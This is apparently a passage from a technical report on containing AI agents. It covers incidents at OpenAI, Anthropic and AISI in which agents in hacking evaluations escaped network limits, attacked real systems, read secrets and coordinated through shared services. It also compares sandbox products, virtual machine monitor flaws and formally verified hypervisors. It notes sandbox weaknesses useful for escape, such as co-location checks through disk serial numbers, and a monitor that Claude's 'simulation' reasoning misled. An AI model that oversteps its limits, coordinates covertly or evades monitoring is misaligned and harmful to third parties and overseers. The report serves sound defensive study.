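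The discovery on 5 July was more serious, because responders found an unauthorized user account and programs that had been added to the server and could run commands on it. They removed the shared credential, blocked the flaw and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. These repairs were sensible for a compromised server, but they did not prevent the agents from communicating, and the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand the significance of that communication. Testing resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet just after midnight.

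An alert protects a system only if someone can stop the agents soon after it arrives. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over the worker node.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but the responders on 27 June had already identified the problem and decided to let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

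### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM and at first gave none of them outbound network access. It blocked access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment. In the longer term, it plans to add two independent layers of network limits, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services, and building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once.

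The microVMs strengthen a boundary that mattered relatively little in this incident. An agent inside a microVM with the same access to Artifactory could have posted the same messages and reached the same websites. A microVM around the agent also wouldn't have protected the worker node, because the escape there was from Artifactory's own container. Supporting services need isolation as strong as the agents' own, since an agent may run code in them.

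Two layers of network limits help if one is misconfigured or an agent breaks it. They help less with an approved service, because the operator has to allow traffic to it through both layers. A flaw in that service then lets an agent through both layers at once, which adds to c, the chance of a shared flaw. Removing or hardening shared services is therefore the most important change on OpenAI's list.

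Agents will still need software, and some OpenAI workloads may use a service that supplies cached internet content. To avoid creating another message board, such a service should give each run a separate, read-only view and hide what other runs have requested. An operator could also install the packages agents are likely to need in advance. This is less convenient, but many agents would then not need to contact a package server.

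### How much one company's account can support

The incident happened at one company, under conditions that made an attack more likely. The agents had hacking tasks, some apparently impossible, and budgets that allowed many to run for days. In a preliminary test after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the company's commercial products. A similar drop in the number of attackers, from 700 to seven, would probably have made the attack much smaller. But one agent found the way into Hugging Face's files, so a large reduction in the average risk would not rule out a breach.

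METR's investigation supports the central facts about the message board, but it has limits. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July and did not assess the extent of the security breach or check OpenAI's report. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it says so. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved and made errors that took them some time to notice.

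Hugging Face's own investigation provides another check on OpenAI's account. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its records and had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later recovered. OpenAI is the main source for the events of 19 July and for the claim that no virtual machine escape occurred. OpenAI disclosed the loss of its own cluster, so it is less likely to have hidden a hypervisor escape, but agents that tampered with records could have hidden one from OpenAI.

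The account has also changed over time. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI staff speaking at a conference in early August had traced the breach's origins to 7 May. The technical report, published three weeks later, dates the first file in Artifactory to 20 April.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 runs, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

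In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error in tests built by an outside partner had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Claude worked alone in each run.

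In both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the network limits failed and the agents did not need to defeat a hypervisor. Claude got out through an open connection, while OpenAI's agents exploited zero-days. The Anthropic cases also involved no cooperation between agents, so they provide no evidence about shared services or the risk of running many agents at once. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

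Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation. This reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which missed the incident when tested on the transcript. That result is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that similar monitoring would have caught its agents in time.

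An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in July is closer to OpenAI's in one respect. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had permission to use the internet. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. But one left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these messages.

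GitHub served the same purpose there as Artifactory had at OpenAI, but AISI could not rebuild GitHub or remove it from the internet. An operator who lets agents write to public websites therefore cannot assume that the agents' attempts are independent, even if no agent escapes its virtual machine and every internal service is secure.

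## Small and formally verified isolation layers

After the July incident, OpenAI moved the workloads in its research environment into microVMs. Past attacks and tests can expose weaknesses in an isolation layer but cannot establish that it is strong. Engineers try to provide that assurance by keeping the layer small, so that there is less code to get wrong, or by proving mathematically that certain failures are impossible.

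### Firecracker and gVisor

Firecracker gives a guest very few devices and is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that would write past the end of a buffer or use memory after releasing it, the mistakes behind VENOM and the 2026 KVM nesting flaws. A companion program, the jailer, starts each Firecracker process with a restricted view of the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as "a second line of defense" in case a guest breaks out, but the bulletin reports a flaw in the jailer itself that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

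Small programs also grow. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) gives a figure of 85,000, which is still about a sixteenth of QEMU's size.

gVisor needs no virtualization hardware, because the Sentry is an application kernel that runs as an ordinary process. This matters to anyone renting a virtual machine. Firecracker's guests would run at L2 there, and the provider would have to switch on nesting and accept the extra risk s. gVisor adds a boundary on the same machine without that risk. In exchange, the operator relies on a rewritten version of the very large Linux system-call interface, and not on a boundary that the processor enforces.

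Both programs still make system calls to the host kernel. Firecracker's filter permits 55 and the Sentry's permits 84. The counts from 2020 were 36 for Firecracker and 53 to 68 for gVisor, although part of the difference may come from how researchers counted.

### Five sandbox products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products that developers use to run AI-written code. They installed each on the same physical server with default settings and examined the host interfaces it uses, the host details it reveals, the extra Linux protections an operator can add, its published flaws, its patching delays and its public fuzzing. They did not try to break out of the products, and they excluded side channels and attacks between customers. They did not combine the results into one score, because operators have different priorities.

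| Product | Isolation software | Host system calls used in a heavy test | Host details revealed, out of 28 checks | Flaws published in two years | Isolation software in the default installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker | 13 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, a microVM VMM | 8 | 1 | 2 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun, a microVM VMM | 25 | 0 | 0 | Current |
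| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 2 | 3 | Current |
| Daytona | runc, ordinary containers | 62 | 10 | 4 | Current |

The numbers in the first two columns follow from the design. A container shares the host's kernel, so it uses more of that kernel and reveals more about the host. Daytona's containers could read the serial numbers of the host's disks. Two sub-agents could compare those serial numbers to confirm that they were on the same machine, which they would need to know before using a covert channel through the processor.

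How well a product was patched did not depend on how strong its isolation was. Arrakis stayed on a Cloud Hypervisor version from February 2025 while the developers published 12 releases, including two rounds that fixed serious flaws. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five, but its default installation fetched a recent version of runc along with Docker. E2B's figure applies to customers who host it themselves, since outsiders cannot see which version its cloud service runs. An operator who chooses a product for its small VMM may therefore get an old version of that VMM.

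Default settings also undid some of the isolation. In Arrakis, an ordinary program inside the guest can open /dev/kvm, the file for starting virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed that KVM responded, but they did not create a virtual machine. An agent in that sandbox probably wouldn't need administrator rights to reach the nesting code that produced Januscape and its successors. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's system-call filter, and an operator cannot turn the filter back on without editing Daytona's source code.

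The zero for libkrun is not evidence of quality, because flaws may have gone unnoticed. The study found no sign that its developers fuzz it, and it has had far fewer users than Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking for this reason. Firecracker's public code contains no fuzzer either, although Amazon may run one privately. Of the five, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. None of gVisor's three recent flaws was an escape, while all four of runc's were.

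gVisor's developers usually release a fix long before they announce the flaw. For four recent flaws the interval ranged from 165 to 458 days. This protects people who update promptly, but it gives attackers the same head start against everyone else.

One of the study's measures is hard to interpret. It takes 14 kernel features that past attackers have exploited and counts how many can be reached from inside each sandbox. gVisor does best, with five. But a program in a microVM makes its system calls to the guest's own kernel, so many of the features counted as reachable seem to be in a kernel that is itself inside the sandbox.

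The study also assumed that a flaw in the host kernel would let a microVM guest escape only if the VMM had a flaw too. PwnEscape disproved this five months later. In the two years the study covers, the five isolation programs together had 11 published flaws and the Linux kernel had about 3,500. Most of the kernel flaws have nothing to do with guests, but using a small VMM does not reduce the amount of code in the host kernel.

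### A flaw in a memory-safe VMM

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a flaw in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. It was easy to crash the process this way, but Mythos Preview did not manage to build a working exploit that did more.

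Rust checks ordinary code for memory safety, but a programmer can mark a passage as unsafe and handle raw memory addresses there. A VMM must do this because it shares memory with its guest and has to address that memory directly. The programmer is then responsible for checking these operations, as in C, and the flaw was in one of them. Rust still helps because reviewers can see which passages are marked unsafe and read those most closely.

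Carlini and colleagues withheld the product's name because no fix was available when they wrote. It was probably Firecracker. MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-5747, has the same publication date as their April report, describes the same kind of error and credits Anthropic with the discovery. The list of disclosed flaws that Anthropic (2026) updated in November also includes this CVE, but does not link it to the April report, so the identification is an inference.

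The Firecracker flaw was in code that connects virtual devices to the guest. An attacker needed administrator rights in the guest, and running code on the host also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. The flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, and Amazon fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. The earliest affected version is fairly late, which suggests the flaw arrived as Firecracker grew. E2B's default version for self-hosting still lacked the fix at least 44 days after Amazon released it.

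An attacker who gained control of the process would then have had to get past the jailer and the 55-call filter. Memory safety made this kind of flaw rarer, and confinement limited what an attacker could do with it. Neither protection applies to the Linux kernel, and Trail of Bits' agent used flaws there to crash a Firecracker host, though it did not escape.

### What a proof of isolation states

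Testing tries some inputs, but a proof covers all of them, including ones that nobody has thought of. The usual statement for isolation is noninterference. Write s ≈ t if two states of the whole machine look identical to guest A, meaning that A's memory and registers hold the same values in both. Isolation then follows from two conditions:

- If another guest takes a step that changes the machine from s to s′, then s ≈ s′.
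- If s ≈ t and A takes the same step in both, leading to s′ and t′, then s′ ≈ t′.

The first condition means that other guests cannot alter anything A can see. The second means that the result of A's actions depends only on what A could already see. Suppose two copies of the machine are identical except for a secret in guest B's memory, which is 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. By applying both conditions at each step the machine takes, we can show that A sees the same thing in both copies, so A cannot learn the secret.

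Researchers normally prove this for a short mathematical specification and then prove refinement, meaning that the real code never does anything the specification forbids. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, verifies both proofs. Refinement does not always preserve secrecy. If a specification allows a result to be either 0 or 1, code that always returns B's secret bit satisfies the specification but leaks the bit.

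The proof also depends on what the researchers include in a state. If their model has no caches and no clock, two states count as identical even when A could tell them apart by timing its reads.

### seL4 and SeKVM

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only the most basic functions and runs everything else as ordinary processes. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C follow its specification. Among other things, this rules out buffer overflows and use-after-free errors in that code. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) later proved a form of noninterference for seL4, which covers information passed through memory but not through timing.

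seL4 can run guests, with a separate VMM process for each. A flaw in one VMM should then expose only its own guest. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) describe a practical trial in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Professional attackers received full control of one Linux guest on an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not get from there to the flight software. One failed attack is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with a proof.

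The original proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of reusable tools. At that rate, proving all 85,000 lines of Firecracker would take almost 200 person-years. It would probably take less now because proof tools have improved since 2009, but researchers still have good reason to prove as little code as possible.

*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes SeKVM, a version of KVM that moves control of guests' memory and processor state into a core of about 3,800 lines. The core runs with more privilege than the rest of KVM and Linux. Li and colleagues proved that it keeps each guest's data secret and unaltered even if an attacker controls everything outside the core. SeKVM ran most application tests within about 10% of ordinary KVM's speed.

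The first proof assumed correct hardware and excluded side channels. It also assumed that guests encrypt their own network and disk traffic, because the untrusted part of the system handles it. The proof used a simplified model of how processor cores see one another's writes to memory. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2021) extended the proof to the looser ordering of real Arm processors.

The isolation guaranteed by SeKVM's theorem would limit the damage from some of the 2026 flaws. PwnEscape, for example, was in Linux networking, which SeKVM leaves outside its core. A similar attack on SeKVM could still take over the host's Linux system, but it could not read other guests' memory, which is most of the protection a cloud with many customers wants.

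A company containing an agent may need more than the theorem guarantees. An agent that controlled the host's Linux system could use its network connections, read any credentials stored there and stop the other guests, since the theorem does not guarantee that guests keep running. The company would have to treat that Linux system as part of the sandbox and keep keys and network controls outside it.

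### Verified hypervisors in commercial use

Amazon has adopted the same division in its cloud. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine for its Graviton5 servers. This small component controls access to guests' memory. Amazon's engineers wrote it in Rust and use the proof assistant Isabelle to verify it. The announcement did not cover Amazon's Intel and AMD servers, which many customers need for existing software.

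Google's pKVM, which arrived with Android 13, protects Android's kernel and the virtual machines on a phone from each other. Like SeKVM, it has a small privileged core, but it has no comparable proof. *Ghost in the Android Shell* (Memarian, Simner and colleagues, 2025) presents a precise specification of pKVM that a computer compares with the running code during tests. This catches errors only on the paths that the tests exercise. In 2025 pKVM also gained a certificate at the highest level of an industry scheme called SESIP, which involves expert attempts to break in. The certificate is good evidence of quality, but it does not prove that the code is correct.

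No published proof for any of these systems seems to cover nested virtualization. SeKVM's proof could not have covered it, because KVM's nesting code for Arm entered Linux years later. A host's owner needs a proof that L1 and all its nested guests together can reach only what L1 could reach alone. This would require verifying how L0 merges page tables and restores L1's state, which is where the 2026 flaws occurred. Showing that L1 is protected from L2 would require a second proof, which would depend on the hypervisor that L1's owner installed.

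An operator using a verified hypervisor can add a second layer of isolation without nesting hypervisors by running gVisor or containers inside each guest. The two layers share little code, so c stays low, and s is zero.

### What remains outside the proofs

The first assumption behind a proof is that the hardware works as documented. L1 Terminal Fault broke this assumption by allowing guests to read data that correct page tables denied them. Random faults in memory chips can break it too. Verified software can flush caches between guests, but its developers have to know which hidden parts of the processor need flushing, and manufacturers have been wrong about that more than once.

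Devices are another gap in verification, because verified cores stay small by leaving drivers and virtual devices to other software. A physical device that can write to memory directly must also be trusted, unless the verified core restricts it with an IOMMU.

A proof about code does not cover an operator's choices either. If an operator gives a guest access to a folder or a management interface, a correct hypervisor will provide that access. The Arrakis and Daytona defaults would be just as unwise on a verified core.

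Li and colleagues' proof does not cover information that a guest releases intentionally, because guests have to send and receive data. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server that they had permission to contact, and every theorem described here could have held while they did so.

### Separate machines and disposable sandboxes

Physical separation removes several of these assumptions, because the only code left to verify between agents is in the network and the services on it. It is also easy to check, since an administrator can see which machine runs which agent.

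The main drawback of giving every agent its own machine is idle hardware, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to reply. If each agent uses 10% of a machine on average, this takes ten times as many machines as perfect sharing would. An agent with full control of a physical machine can also try to alter its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Such a change could survive a disk wipe, so the operator also has to check the firmware before giving the machine to the next user.

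A compromise is to give each project or customer its own machine and run its sub-agents there in microVMs. An escape would then expose the other sub-agents on that machine but no one else's work. Less capacity sits idle because the sub-agents share the machine.

Disposable sandboxes limit how long an attacker keeps control, rather than what the attacker can reach. If a malicious package takes over a sandbox at a random moment, and the operator replaces the sandbox every T hours, the attacker keeps control for T/2 hours on average. That is 15 days for a sandbox replaced monthly and half an hour for one replaced hourly. Replacing the sandbox does not remove an attacker who has reached the host, which the operator must rebuild separately.

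Perot and Chen did not fully trust the source code of a web browser, so they built it inside a temporary gVisor container, copied out the finished browser and deleted the container. This protected the host from malicious build scripts, but any malicious code in the browser itself would have been copied out too, so they ran the browser in another gVisor sandbox.

Replacing sandboxes also takes time. If setting one up takes two minutes and the operator replaces it every ten minutes, a fifth of the time goes on preparation. Much of that preparation is installing software, so frequent replacement also means more traffic to a package server. If the operator starts every sandbox from a prepared image instead, someone has to keep the image up to date, or each new sandbox will start with the same unpatched flaws.
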